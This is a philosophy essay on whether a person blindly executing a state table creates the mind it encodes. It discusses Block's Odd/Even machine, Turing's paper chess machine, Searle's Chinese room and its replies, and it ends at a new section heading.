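# Can a person blindly executing a state table bring about the mind the table encodes?

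## What does it mean for a person to execute a state table?

In some thought experiments in the philosophy of mind, a person does a computer's work by hand. The person receives marks on paper, looks them up in a list of rules, then writes other marks and passes those out. The rules could describe a sum or a game, but in the cases that interest philosophers they describe how a thinking being moves from one state to the next, and the person following them doesn't know this. Does a mind other than the person's own then exist? And does anything the person thinks, feels or fails to understand during the work affect the answer?

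A state table, or machine table, is a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies, for a given state and input, which output to produce and which state to go to next. The operator is the person who looks up the rules and carries them out. The encoded mind is the mind whose organisation the table describes. The hand-run system consists of the operator, the table, the written records, and the inputs and outputs. A person can execute a small table by hand, but nobody has written a state table for a human mind, and a person could hardly get through one second of that mind's life by hand.

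### A machine with two states

The philosopher Ned Block uses a machine that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s. Block (1996), in *What is Functionalism?*, gives it two states, S1 and S2, and starts it in S1. In its simplest form the only input is 1, and the table has a single row. A second row lets the machine receive 0 as well:

| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
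| 1 | output "Odd", go to S2 | output "Even", go to S1 |
| 0 | output "Even", stay in S1 | output "Odd", stay in S2 |

The row for 0 differs from the one in the revised text of Block's essay, where the two outputs are swapped. Block admits that his version gives the wrong output if the first input is a 0, but it does so on every 0. After a 1 and then a 0, for example, it gives "Even", although only one 1 has come in. An operator following that table would make the same mistake each time and would have no way to notice, because the rules contain nothing about counting.

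Suppose that the operator has a card reading "S1", and that three slips of paper arrive bearing 1, 0 and 1.

1. The card reads S1 and the slip reads 1. The operator writes "Odd" and replaces the card with one that reads S2.
2. The card reads S2 and the slip reads 0. The operator writes "Odd" and leaves the card alone.
3. The card reads S2 and the slip reads 1. The operator writes "Even" and puts the S1 card back.

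All three answers are right. The operator only needed to tell the marks apart and find the right square of the table. The work would have gone the same way if "Odd" and "Even" had been replaced with two meaningless squiggles.

Gears can do the same job. A wheel has two resting positions, and a sign fixed to it shows "Even" in one and "Odd" in the other. Each 1 pushes the wheel half a turn, and each 0 leaves it where it is. In an electronic version, a circuit holds either a high or a low voltage, and each 1 flips it. S1 is then a wheel position in one machine and a voltage in the other, while for the operator it was a card. Block also describes a version in which two people run the one-row table, each in charge of one square. One answers "Odd" and hands the turn over, and the other answers "Even" and hands it back. The state of the machine is whose turn it is, and neither person has to keep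 count.

According to Block, the nature of S1 is entirely relational. Being in S1 means being in the first of two states that lead to each other, and to the outputs, as the table specifies. The definition includes nothing about wheels, voltages or cards.

### Turing's human computer

Historically, the machine was a substitute for the human operator. When the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote his 1936 paper on computable numbers, a "computer" was a person who calculated, and Turing arrived at his machine by asking what such a person does. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who included the paper in his edited collection of Turing's writings, *The Essential Turing* (2004), treats it as the founding work of modern computing.

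Turing pictures somebody working on paper divided into squares, as in a child's arithmetic book. What the person does at any moment depends only on the symbols in view and the person's "state of mind". Turing takes both to be limited. A person can see only so many squares at a glance, and the states of mind that matter are finite in number because, among infinitely many, some would be so alike that the person would confuse them. He then breaks the work into steps too small to divide further. In each step, the person changes one symbol or looks at a nearby square, and may pass into another state of mind. A machine can do the same work if it has a state for each of the person's states of mind and scans the symbols the person would have in view. The result is a state table for a machine that can also write on a tape and read it back, so its state need not hold all of its memory. Copeland points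 out that such machines, simple as they are, can compute anything that any computer on the market can compute. A person with the right table and unlimited paper and patience could therefore do so too.

A second version of Turing's argument matters more here because it replaces the state of mind with a written note, which he calls its "counterpart". The person can always break off, forget the work, and come back to it later, provided that he leaves a note explaining how to go on. Turing supposes that the person never does more than one step at a sitting, so each note must enable him to carry out one step and write the next note. At every stage, the note and the symbols on the tape together determine how far the calculation has got.

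This is a claim about calculation, which Turing made to show that his machines could compute every number that people would naturally regard as computable. He showed that the operator's memory of the work, and any grasp of where it is heading, can be moved from the head to paper without harming the calculation. He did not claim that a note has moods or sensations. The operator must still be able to read a note and be willing to act on it, and much of the later dispute is about whether this remaining role matters.

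### The paper machine and the chess game

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing called a program that a person carries out a "paper machine". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the rules were in ordinary language, and the operator of Turing's chess-playing paper machine did not need to know how to play chess, or even that the strings of letters and numbers going in and out were chess moves. The entry links the idea to Turing's wartime work on German ciphers, when he wrote instructions for human computers who did not need to know what the instructions were for.

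Turing tried such a program himself. He and the economist David Champernowne drew up a set of chess rules in 1948, and Champernowne's wife, a beginner, played against it and lost. Turing later wrote a second set. The machine was to consider each of its own moves and each reply, follow up captures until none remained, and then compare the material on the two sides, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3½, a rook as 5 and a queen as 10. If several moves tied, a score for position decided between them. Much of that score came from taking, for most pieces, the square root of the number of moves the piece could make.

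The surviving game was played against a colleague, Alick Glennie, in Manchester. *Reconstructing Turing's "Paper Machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) dates it to 1952 and reports that the paper machine lost in 29 moves. The paper gives the time per move as more than half an hour in one place and fifteen to twenty minutes in another. Even at fifteen minutes a move, the game would have taken over seven hours of arithmetic; a modern computer applies the rules to a position in less than five milliseconds. *Turing, Kasparov and the future* (Haworth, 2013) dates the game to 1951. It also corrects the common mistake that Turing used the 1948 program, known as Turochamp, against Glennie; he used the second set of rules.

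In 2004 the software company ChessBase programmed the rules and found that the program chose a different move from Turing's in ten places, beginning with the first. Turing had opened by moving the king's pawn two squares, but his rules favored moving it one. The longer move earns 0.4 points for the pawn's advance and the shorter earns 0.2, but the rules deduct 1.4 points for the exposed king after the longer move and only 1.0 after the shorter, so the shorter move scores 0.2 higher. In his notes Turing had marked his choice as scoring higher than every alternative. Mathias Feist, who programmed the reconstruction, concluded that Turing never calculated the score for the shorter move, since any chess player would dismiss it at a glance. Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own program from the same rules and got most of the same discrepancies, so ChessBase probably did not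 misread the rules. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told the team to look for the bug in Turing. Champernowne, recalling the 1948 trial, admitted that he and Turing had been "a bit slapdash" with the arithmetic.

It is not obvious who was playing against Glennie. Turing moved the pieces, but on most turns he did not choose the moves as a player does. He had also written the rules, basing them on an analysis of how he thought at the board, and he called the resulting play a "caricature of my own". One could say that he was playing indirectly, as the author of the rules. That answer fails if someone else follows the rules while their author is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case, in which an operator who has never heard of chess sits alone in a closed room and produces slips of paper that people outside read as moves. The operator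 does not seem to know how to play, yet a recognisable game is going on, with replies that fit the opponent's moves. The natural candidate for the player is the whole system of operator, manual and paper. The encyclopedia also describes a harder variant, in which the operator has memorised the rules and does everything mentally, so the system no longer includes a manual or paper.

Turing asked a related question about who should get the credit if a chess program found combinations that were new and interesting to its programmer. He compared the programmer to a Defence Minister who orders research into a counter to the bow and arrow, and asked whether the minister or the inventor of the shield should get the credit. He did not answer, though most people would credit the inventor.

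The Glennie game is a poor but instructive example of blind execution, because Turing's knowledge of chess apparently changed the first move. An operator who did not know chess could have made arithmetic errors but could not have made this kind of error.

### Functionalism and implementation

Saying that a system has a mind is a bigger step than saying that it plays chess. The main theory that would justify this step is functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does in a system, not by what it is made of. Block presents functionalism as the lesson of the Odd/Even example applied to minds. On this view, pain is defined by its relations to tacks, anxiety and cries of "ouch", just as S1 is defined by its relations to its inputs, S2 and its outputs.

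The definition proceeds in steps. Take a theory T that sets out how mental states cause one another, how stimuli cause them and how they cause behaviour. Block's deliberately silly sample says that sitting on a tack causes pain, and that pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". Remove the mental words and put variables F₁, F₂ and so on in their places, keeping the words for inputs (i) and outputs (o). If "pain" was the seventeenth of n mental words, the definition reads:

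x is in pain = ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁, …, Fₙ, i₁, …, o₁, …) and x is in F₁₇]

∃ means "there is", so x is in pain if there are states related as the theory requires and x is in the one that occupies pain's place in the theory. Functionalists disagree about whether the theory should make explicit our common sense about the mind or come from scientific psychology. The choice affects how much inner detail a table must capture to encode a mind.

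The formula doesn't mention neurons, gears or people. Block remarks that a machine description allows for a machine run by an immaterial soul, provided the soul acts as the table prescribes. It also allows for a vast army of people acting as the brain of a robot body. A functionalist who takes the definition literally has to say that the army would be in pain whenever its organisation met the conditions. Block doubts this, and thinks a theory that attributes minds so readily may be too liberal.

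The answer depends on when a physical process carries out a computation, a relation that philosophers call implementation, instantiation or realisation. An early proposal required only that physical states be matched one by one with states in the table. Block uses a bucket of water to show why this is too easy. Suppose someone shouts "one" at the bucket, waits, and shouts "one" again. Afterwards, they call the bucket's physical condition at the first shout S1 and the heat it gave off or absorbed "Odd", then call its condition at the second shout S2 and the heat exchanged then "Even". By this method, the bucket has detected parity, and almost anything has computed almost anything.

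The bucket would not have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Implementing a table depends on what a system would do on every input, as well as what it did. If a system in state S1 receives a 1, it must go to S2, and it must also be true that it would have done what the table specifies for 0 if a 0 had come instead. Suppose an operator ignores the slips and copies "Odd, Odd, Even" from a crib sheet. If the slips happen to read 1, 0, 1, the output is the same as an honest operator's. If they had read 1, 1, 1, the cheat would have written the same words and got the last two wrong. Only the honest operator implements the table, and the two differ only in what they would have done with other slips. By the same standard, the Glennie game was only partly a run of Turing's rules. What else implementation requires is disputed.

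Writers sometimes confuse consciousness with understanding. A system is conscious if it has experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. It understands if it grasps what symbols mean. The American philosopher John Searle ties the two closely together. He devised the Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one can reject this link between consciousness and understanding. Running a program might then produce understanding without experience, and a robot might have the consciousness of a dog while understanding no language. An argument that the hand-run system does not understand is therefore not by itself an argument that it has no experience, or vice versa.

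The dispute about hand execution is about feeling, not about how clever the outputs look. Turing is famous for proposing that a computer which could pass for a human in written conversation should count as intelligent, but in his chess essay he treated feeling as a separate question. He believed one could make a machine whose answers nobody could tell from a person's. As for whether one could make a machine that had feelings "like you and I do", he wrote that he would never know, any more than he could be quite certain that other people felt as he did. Both sides of the dispute can accept that the answers coming out of the room are perfect, and they will still disagree about whether anybody is there besides the operator.

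### How the operator's mind might matter

People who think the operator's mind matters can mean different things by that. Each claim below has a different consequence if gears replace the operator while the table and records stay the same.

The operator's mind might be evidence about whether the whole system understands. The operator looks inward, finds no understanding of Chinese or chess, and concludes that the system has none. On this view, replacing the operator with gears would remove the evidence without changing whether the system understands, so the inference depends on whether the operator could detect a second mind if there were one.

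The person's own thinking might instead spoil the computation. Turing's pawn move is a mild case, since he used his own judgement in place of a rule. A more radical worry applies even to an operator who never makes a mistake. Each step happens because a person reads a rule and decides to obey it, so perhaps one state of the encoded mind does not cause the next in the way that implementation requires. If so, a machine made of gears might produce a mind even though a person carefully following the same table could not.

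A third possibility is that the person does carry out the computation, but their own mind prevents it from bringing about the encoded one. There may be a principle that one conscious being cannot be a working part of another. Gears would again succeed where the person fails, but this time because gears are not conscious. How the person came to follow the rules would make no difference.

Finally, the operator's mind might be a source of the encoded mind's experience. Somebody could hold that any feeling in the hand-run system must come from the operator, the only part that uncontroversially feels. The encoded mind would then either get its consciousness from the operator or consist of the operator's own experience arranged differently. On this view, replacing the operator with gears would end the encoded mind, and the operator's boredom or pain might change what it is like to be that mind,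 even if every mark on the paper stayed the same.

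## Does the operator's failure to understand show that nothing understands?

The best-known attempt to use the operator's mind as evidence is the Chinese room. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, used it to argue against the view, which he called strong AI, that a computer with the right program literally understands. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one of Searle's sample stories, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. A reader will say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's program could answer such questions because it held general information about restaurants.

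Searle tests a theory of mind by imagining that his own mind works as the theory describes. He pictures himself alone in a locked room with a batch of Chinese writing that he can't read. He then receives a second batch and a third, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and handing certain symbols back. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules and his skill at following them become so good that readers outside find both sets of answers equally convincing. The English questions serve as a control, because the same person answers convincingly in both languages but knows what only the English answers are about.

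Block's version, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, is closer to a state table. A blackboard in the room shows the number 17. When a slip comes in, the operator takes book 17 from the shelf, looks up the squiggles on the slip and checks the marks on a scratch pad. Following the book's instructions, he changes the marks on the pad, sends out more squiggles and replaces the 17 on the board with 193. The number on the board records the current state, as the card did for the Odd/Even machine, and the pad serves as memory. Block also imagines a much richer program than Schank's, which describes the symbol processing in the head of an actual Chinese speaker.

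The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises Searle's argument in three lines:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any computing system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. The operator could run this program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So strong AI is false.

The phrase "computing system" is ambiguous. If it refers to the operator, the argument works, and no program can make whoever runs it understand Chinese. If it refers to the operator together with the books, the pad and the board, the second line is about only one component, and Searle needs another step, from "the operator does not understand" to "nothing here understands". He takes that step very quickly, writing that in the Chinese case "the computer is me". His opponents hadn't been careful about this either. The encyclopedia notes that Schank credited the computer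 with understanding in the title of a 1978 paper, but the program in the text.

### From the operator to the system

According to the systems reply, the operator is only part of what runs the program, and the whole hand-run system understands. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* presents this as a charge that Searle has drawn our attention to the wrong agent. The philosopher Georges Rey compared the person in the room to a computer's central processing unit (CPU), the chip that carries out instructions. Block adds that the CPU is one of many chips in a computer, and that if thinking computers ever exist, their CPUs won't think but will be parts of things that do.

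We ask the operator whether he understands because, unlike a chip helping to print a letter, he can answer. Margaret Boden, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, emphasized that the operator is a conscious agent and a CPU isn't. The thought experiment therefore encourages us to look at everything from the position of the component that does the clerical work, and from there we could easily miss the larger picture.

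In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, Copeland distinguishes the operator, whom he names Joe Soap, from the system whose conversation comes out of the slot. Joe says that he doesn't understand, and Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. Copeland objects that this is like learning that a firm's cleaner, Bill, has sold no pyjamas to Korea and concluding that the firm has sold none there. He doesn't claim that the system understands. In the case of Schank's program, he accepts Searle's conclusion that it doesn't and rejects only the argument for it.

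Defenders of the systems reply often don't separate two claims. The first is that the operator's ignorance doesn't settle whether the system understands. The second is that the system does understand, which needs its own argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the second claim when he wrote that a system with the apparent capacity to understand Chinese would have to understand it. This assumes that good answers prove understanding, which Searle denies. Searle complains that the systems reply begs the question, and he is right about Kurzweil's argument, but his complaint doesn't affect Copeland's objection.

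In *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, the computer scientist Robert Damper makes two objections to Copeland. The first concerns a later version of the example, in which a clerk has no taxable assets in Japan but his organisation might. Damper finds the comparison unfair because company law creates organisations precisely so that they can own things, and nothing comparable has given rooms the power to understand. This would matter if Copeland were arguing that rooms understand in the way that companies own, but he only needs one case in which a whole has a property that a part lacks. Damper's second objection is that if the systems reply means only that the system *could* understand, it already includes Copeland's point. This seems correct, but it doesn't help Searle.

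According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shaffer's *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009) argues that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, but that a version about possibility succeeds because there are possible worlds in which understanding emerges from complex symbol manipulation. The operator's failure to understand doesn't settle whether the actual world is one of them.

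### The memorised program

Searle answers the systems reply by supposing that the operator memorises the rules and the stock of symbols and does every calculation in his head. The operator could even work outdoors. The whole system is now inside him, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, since it is "just a part of him".

The operator might come to understand something. Damper recalls learning his multiplication tables by rote and coming to feel that he understood multiplication as he used them on problems. But he concedes that a child has a teacher who connects the tables with the problems, while Searle's operator doesn't know that anybody is asking him questions. It seems fair to grant that the operator understands nothing and examine what Searle infers from it.

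If the operator memorizes the books and works outdoors, an observer sees only one man, but Block points out that the system's other components are still there. When the program requires the contents of one register to go into another, the operator in the room copies from one piece of paper to another, and outdoors he must do the same with remembered pieces of paper. He now does the work of both the CPU and the memory.

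The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares memorising the program to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's example of Otto, a man who has lost much of his memory and regains his powers of recall by keeping notebooks. If Otto can gain an ability by writing information down, then Searle's operator should gain whatever abilities the room had by memorising the program. But when Otto looks up an address, he comes to believe that something is there, whereas the operator recalls a rule and comes to believe that one shape goes with another. The operator has gained the room's ability to produce the replies, but nothing in this process would make the encoded mind's beliefs, if there are any, his own.

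According to Copeland, the memorised version assumes that the system is part of the operator and that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can do it. He calls the second assumption the Part-Of principle and notes that Searle never defends it. The principle is plainly false in its most general form, that whatever is true of a part of a person must be true of the person, because a person's heart weighs less than a pound but the whole person weighs more. Searle needs only a narrower principle about understanding and similar abilities.

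Copeland's counterexample is meant to cover these abilities too. In it, researchers imprint a program on a small area of a man's cortex, leaving his own faculties intact. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about past and future. The man watches the formulas and proofs on a screen and doesn't understand them. A part of him can prove theorems that he can't. Searle could insist that the man *can* now prove them, even if he denies it. But then the operator's statement that he doesn't understand Chinese wouldn't be evidence that he doesn't, and the Chinese room argument depends on that evidence.

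Damper finds this story wildly implausible, and it is. The encyclopedia reports a less fanciful example from Copeland's later work, in which he says that modules in our brains solve the tensor equations that enable us to catch cricket balls, though few cricketers could solve a tensor equation themselves. A critic could reply that such a module understands nothing and only behaves as if it solved equations. That may be so, but the critic is then relying on a view about which parts can understand, and no longer on a general principle about parts and wholes.

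The choice of verb also matters. If a man's stomach digests a pizza, then he digests it. In a 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett recalled that Searle had treated understanding the same way. When Dennett claimed that he understood English and his brain didn't, Searle had answered that this was as implausible as saying that he digested pizza and his stomach didn't. Dennett suggested trying other verbs, asking whether a stomach *eats* pizza and which part of a person *enjoys* it. He wanted to show that a whole can do what none of its parts do. The memorised program raises the reverse question of whether a whole must do what one of its parts does. Searle needs the answer to be yes for "understand", as it is for "digest", but he doesn't show that it is.

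Copeland's cellar differs from the memorised program in one way that Searle could exploit. The kidnapped man does nothing while the patch of cortex works and sends its output straight to the screen, whereas the operator consciously and deliberately performs every step himself. Searle could argue that any understanding these acts produce must therefore be the operator's. But people often know what they are doing under one description and not under another, and the operator knows his acts only as matching shapes. Similarly, someone who delivers a sealed letter may end a war without knowing it. Block likewise says that the operator implements a system that understands Chinese but is not necessarily aware of what he is doing "under that description".

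Searle denied that he was arguing from part to whole. In a letter answering Dennett, he accepted the distinction between the system and its parts but called it irrelevant, because neither the man nor the system has any way of attaching meaning to the symbols. Even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have only symbols and rules for moving them about. If this is his real argument, it rests on the general claim that following formal rules never suffices for meaning, and the operator's ignorance only illustrates that claim. Searle joins the claim to the view that brains have causal powers that programs lack. Yet in the same letter, to show that the system can't attach meaning to its symbols, he again asks the reader to imagine that the man has memorised everything and still doesn't understand. He is still relying on the operator for support, so the doubts about the Part-Of principle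 apply here too.

### Two minds in one head

John Haugeland thought that Searle had confused two levels of description. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Haugeland's 2002 paper, Searle asks what it would be like for him to consciously carry out, in his own mind, the operations that are enough for *another* mind, according to a theory. It would presumably be like clerical work, but the theory doesn't predict that experience because it is about the mind that the work is supposed to bring about. Carrying a 1 is a step in long multiplication, but that step doesn't itself multiply two numbers. Similarly, thousands of matched shapes might together make up the encoded mind's memory of a meal, though no single match would be about food.

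Some of Searle's critics had given him an early form of this answer. They said that the man who has memorised everything contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, and that the two have little to do with each other. Searle replied that they aren't even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" comes before "squoggle-squoggle".

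That last sentence is true of the operator, but Searle hasn't shown that it's true of the Chinese subsystem, if there is one. His critics would say that a mind encoded by the rules would be no more acquainted with squiggles than an English speaker is with the firing of her own neurons. This doesn't prove them right, but it does mean that Searle is describing the subsystem from the operator's point of view, when the dispute is about whether the subsystem has its own.

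He also thought that the reply would attribute minds to far too many things. His stomach processes information at some level of description, he said, and instantiates any number of programs, so it should understand things too. A functionalist can answer, as with the bucket of water, that nobody has given a reason to think any stomach implements a Chinese speaker's table, whereas the operator does so by hypothesis.

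Block extends the example to make the two subsystems easier to tell apart. Suppose the operator runs the memorised program as a nine-to-five job. During working hours he does exactly what the program dictates, apart from occasional glances at his watch, which Block compares to a computer's heat and noise because those aren't part of the program either. If someone speaks English to him at eleven in the morning, he may well answer in Chinese, asking the person to speak Chinese. He may even say a badly pronounced "No speak English", a phrase that the Chinese speaker behind the program once memorised, and he may not recognise it as English. At five he stops running the program, and Chinese is meaningless to him again.

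The Chinese system depends on the English one more than the English one depends on it. If the operator quits to become a magician, the Chinese system disappears. If the Chinese system decides to become a magician, it can make plans and express them in Chinese, but it has to put them off until the next morning when the operator stops work at five o'clock. If the program dictates movements that would put him on a flight to China, the operator can quit. This is why Block says that the English system implements the Chinese one, and not the other way round. He also says that the two share a body and that Searle argues invalidly from the fact that one isn't aware of the other's thoughts. He notes that in real cases of multiple personality, one personality often doesn't know about the others. David Cole made the same comparison in the 1980s.

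The comparison with multiple personalities can show that two minds in one head could be unaware of each other, but it doesn't make it likely that memorising a rule book creates a second mind. In a person with multiple personalities, each personality presumably uses the brain in the ordinary way, and none exists because another is following instructions.

Block thinks that Searle's argument fails to show that the Chinese system doesn't think, but he doubts that there is anything it is like to be that system, because consciousness may depend more on how symbol processing is implemented than on the processing itself. Searle holds on other grounds that only something conscious can have genuine thoughts about the world. Block observes that if Searle is right about this, a lack of consciousness would also rule out understanding. That argument relies on a theory of consciousness rather than on the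 operator's failure to understand Chinese.

### Whose answers are they?

According to the virtual mind reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a running program may create an agent that is distinct from both the operator and the whole system. This avoids the awkward claim that the whole system, such as a room full of books, understands when the operator doesn't. Proponents of strong AI should then claim only that running the program creates understanding, and needn't claim that the computer is what understands. Marvin Minsky, and separately Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested this reply when Searle's paper first appeared. Chalmers similarly treats the operator as a mere causal facilitator, whose own experiences have no bearing on the system's.

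The encyclopedia compares virtual agents to characters in a video game. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, though the console itself is neither clever nor stupid.

Cole gave the most detailed argument for this view. He complained that Searle never says much about the actual conversation. Schank's program could answer a few questions about somebody else's visit to a restaurant, but Searle wants his conclusion to cover a program that can talk about anything, as people do. Such a program must also cope with questions like "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Suppose, then, that the people outside ask the operator these questions in English and put them to the program in Chinese. Then they bring in a second program and ask it the same questions in Korean. With some invented details, the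 replies could look like this:

| Question | Operator, in English | Replies in Chinese | Replies in Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| How tall are you? | 1.85 m | 1.60 m | 1.72 m |
| Where do you live? | Leeds | Chengdu | Busan |
| What did you have for breakfast? | Toast | Rice porridge | Nothing, as usual |
| Do you know Chinese? | No | Yes | No |
| Do you know Korean? | No | No | Yes |

The operator writes out every reply in the table, but only those in the first column are his own. He has never been to Chengdu and doesn't care for porridge. If a shorter operator from Toronto took over, only the first column would change. If someone replaced the Chinese rule book, the Chinese replies would change no matter who the operator was. Cole says that, apart from his industriousness, the operator's traits play no causal role in producing the Chinese answers.

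Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, it belongs to someone other than the operator. He extends the argument using the Korean replies, which seem to come from someone who knows Korean but no Chinese, while the Chinese replies seem to come from someone who knows Chinese but no Korean. One mind can't both know and not know Korean, so if there are minds behind the replies, there are two. Neither can be identical with the operator, who knows neither language, and Cole argues that neither can be identical with the single system that produces both sets of replies. He infers that minds are in general more abstract than the physical things that realise them. Rapaport (1990), in his commentary *Computer Processes and Virtual Persons*, was broadly sympathetic and mainly sought to clarify and extend Cole's paper.

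The argument about the single system is weaker than the rest. A defender of the systems reply could say that the building contains two overlapping systems, one made up of the operator and the Chinese books and notes, the other of the operator and the Korean ones. Each has its own memory and could have its own mind, without the need for an additional virtual agent. This objection may matter little, because on either account the operator is a shared component, and we would expect him not to know Chinese.

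A more serious limit is that Cole's conclusion is conditional. The table of replies shows that three different biographies are in play, but biographies are easy to invent. A novelist can give a character a height, a home town and a dislike of breakfast, all different from her own, and nobody concludes that the character has experiences. The video-game comparison has the same weakness, since players don't usually suppose that the clever character understands anything. The Chinese case does differ from the novelist's, because she understands her character's lines and writes them herself, whereas the Chinese replies respond to new questions in a language that the operator can't read. But somebody may have understood Chinese when writing the rules. Cole has shown who would not own the understanding, but this doesn't establish that anyone does.

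### Doubts about a second mind

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad has defended Searle on this point for decades, though he disagrees with him about much else. In a 1989 paper he said that the argument certainly works against the systems reply. *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* (Harnad 2001) reviewed what was right and wrong in the argument. Damper quotes Harnad as calling the memorised version "decisive" and the idea of a further understanding system inside Searle "ad hoc". Harnad thinks such speculations "show only that the CRA [Chinese room argument] is not a proof". Damper remarks that most of Searle's opponents would happily agree with that.

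Harnad's complaint still has some merit. Searle asked what independent grounds anyone had for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese, and found only that the replies were good and that a program produced them. Positing a second mind merely to save strong AI from the operator's testimony is ad hoc. But functionalists already hold that the right organisation makes a mind, because of how well that theory accounts for the minds we know about, and the second mind follows from it. This won't persuade anyone who doubts functionalism, and the Chinese room gives them no new reason to change their minds.

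According to Damper, Harnad thinks the argument shows only that cognition can't be *all* computation, and that Searle went too far if he meant that it can't be computation at all. Harnad also ties understanding closely to feeling, and thinks that feeling requires sensory connections to the world. This makes the question matter more but doesn't change the evidence. If understanding has to include a feeling of understanding, the operator can report that he has no such feeling about Chinese, but he can't report on feelings that aren't his.

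The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose does not find the idea of a second mind believable. He was discussing a version with many operators, which Searle devised to answer people who thought that neural networks escaped the original argument. Searle imagined a gymnasium full of English speakers who carry out the operations of the network's units and connections. In Copeland's more detailed description, the players hand each other plastic tokens, green for a connection that excites and red for one that inhibits, and the number of tokens represents the connection's strength. Each player has a list saying whom to give tokens to and how many, and a trainer shouts corrections. None of the players learns any Chinese. Copeland thinks that inferring from this that the whole gym doesn't understand Chinese is even more obviously fallacious than inferring that the room doesn't understand because its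 single operator doesn't.

Penrose expands the gym to the size of India. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks it very implausible that carrying out an algorithm should bring with it "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that doesn't affect the consciousness of the person doing it. "Disembodied" isn't quite fair, because on the systems reply the understanding has a body of sorts, made up of people, lists and tokens, and on the memorised version it has the operator's brain. It is also unclear whose consciousness the understanding should affect in a crowd of a billion people who each know about only a few tokens.

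Penrose's point has more force when a single operator does everything in his head. A whole conversational mind would then be running in his conscious thoughts, yet he would never get any hint of what it was thinking about. That seems strange, but the size of the task explains much of the strangeness. At each step he is conscious only of matching shapes, and a single thought of the encoded mind might be spread over more of these matches than he could review in a year, so he is in no position to notice it.

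In 2005 Christian Kaernbach reported a behavioural test of the virtual mind reply. In place of Chinese he used a finite field, a number system with a limited number of elements that one can add, subtract, multiply and divide without leaving the system. For example, in arithmetic on a clock with five hours, 3 plus 4 is 2. If the letters A to E stand for 0 to 4, the rule for this sum is "D and E give C". Kaernbach's participants saw only letters, never numbers. They started with the rules in a table and eventually knew them by heart, so they moved from something like the room to something like Searle's outdoor version.

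The uninformed participants mastered the rules and didn't report any knowledge of what the letters meant. Kaernbach then tested whether they had knowledge they couldn't report. He compared their pattern of reaction times with that of a control group who knew what the task was about. If some part of an uninformed participant were treating the letters as numbers, the two patterns might match. They did match rather well, but Kaernbach traced the similarity to memory load and to priming, in which one response makes another quicker. Both come from the form of the task and not from its meaning, and he found no trace of hidden knowledge.

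The result supports Searle's second premise, at least on a small scale, by showing that people can learn a formal system by heart without knowing what it is about. It is a much weaker test of the virtual mind reply. The table for a finite field doesn't encode a mind, so nobody on either side should have expected one to appear. The method is also a problem, because reaction times measure how the participant carries out the steps. A virtual mind would belong to the pattern those steps make up, and there is no obvious reason why it should speed up the participant. Even a positive result would have been hard to interpret, because a participant who had half worked out the arithmetic would give the same reaction times as one hosting a virtual mind that understood it.

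### What the operator's report is worth

One can put a rough figure on the evidence. Let M be the claim that the hand-run system includes a mind, other than the operator's, that understands Chinese. Let R be the operator's honest report that he understands none. By the ordinary rule for weighing evidence,

odds on M after hearing R = odds on M before × P(R given M) / P(R given not-M)

where P stands for probability. If there is no second mind, the operator will almost certainly report that he doesn't understand. If there is one, and it is related to him as the systems reply or the virtual mind reply describes, he will almost certainly report the same thing. The fraction is then close to 1, and somebody who began with even odds should still have about even odds after listening to him.

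The operator's report that he understands no Chinese would count against M if a second mind were likely to affect what he understands. If it had a 50% chance of giving him some understanding of Chinese, the likelihood ratio would fall to about one half, and even odds on M would drop to one to two. Searle's claim that the system is just a part of the man and Penrose's feeling that its understanding ought to affect him are both attempts to justify a figure like this. Neither explains how the effect would occur, and Block's example of the nine-to-five worker shows that the two systems could keep entirely separate memories and plans.

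The operator's report doesn't count in favour of a second mind either. The excellent answers don't show that somebody other than the operator understands, because the story includes them whether or not anybody does. Copeland remarks that if we asked the system whether it understands Chinese, it would say that it does, but that under the terms of the dispute we can't take its word for it. A table that describes a Chinese speaker will produce a "yes" to that question with or without a mind, just as the operator will say "no" in either case.

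The operator's report that he doesn't understand Chinese shows only that running a program for Chinese doesn't make the person running it understand the language, so any understanding in the room isn't his. Any evidence that something else there understands would have to come from how the hand-run system is organised and what such organisation can bring about. He is no better placed to judge either than an outsider who has copies of all the books and watches the number on the blackboard change.

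## Is the operator doing the job of a gear or transistor?

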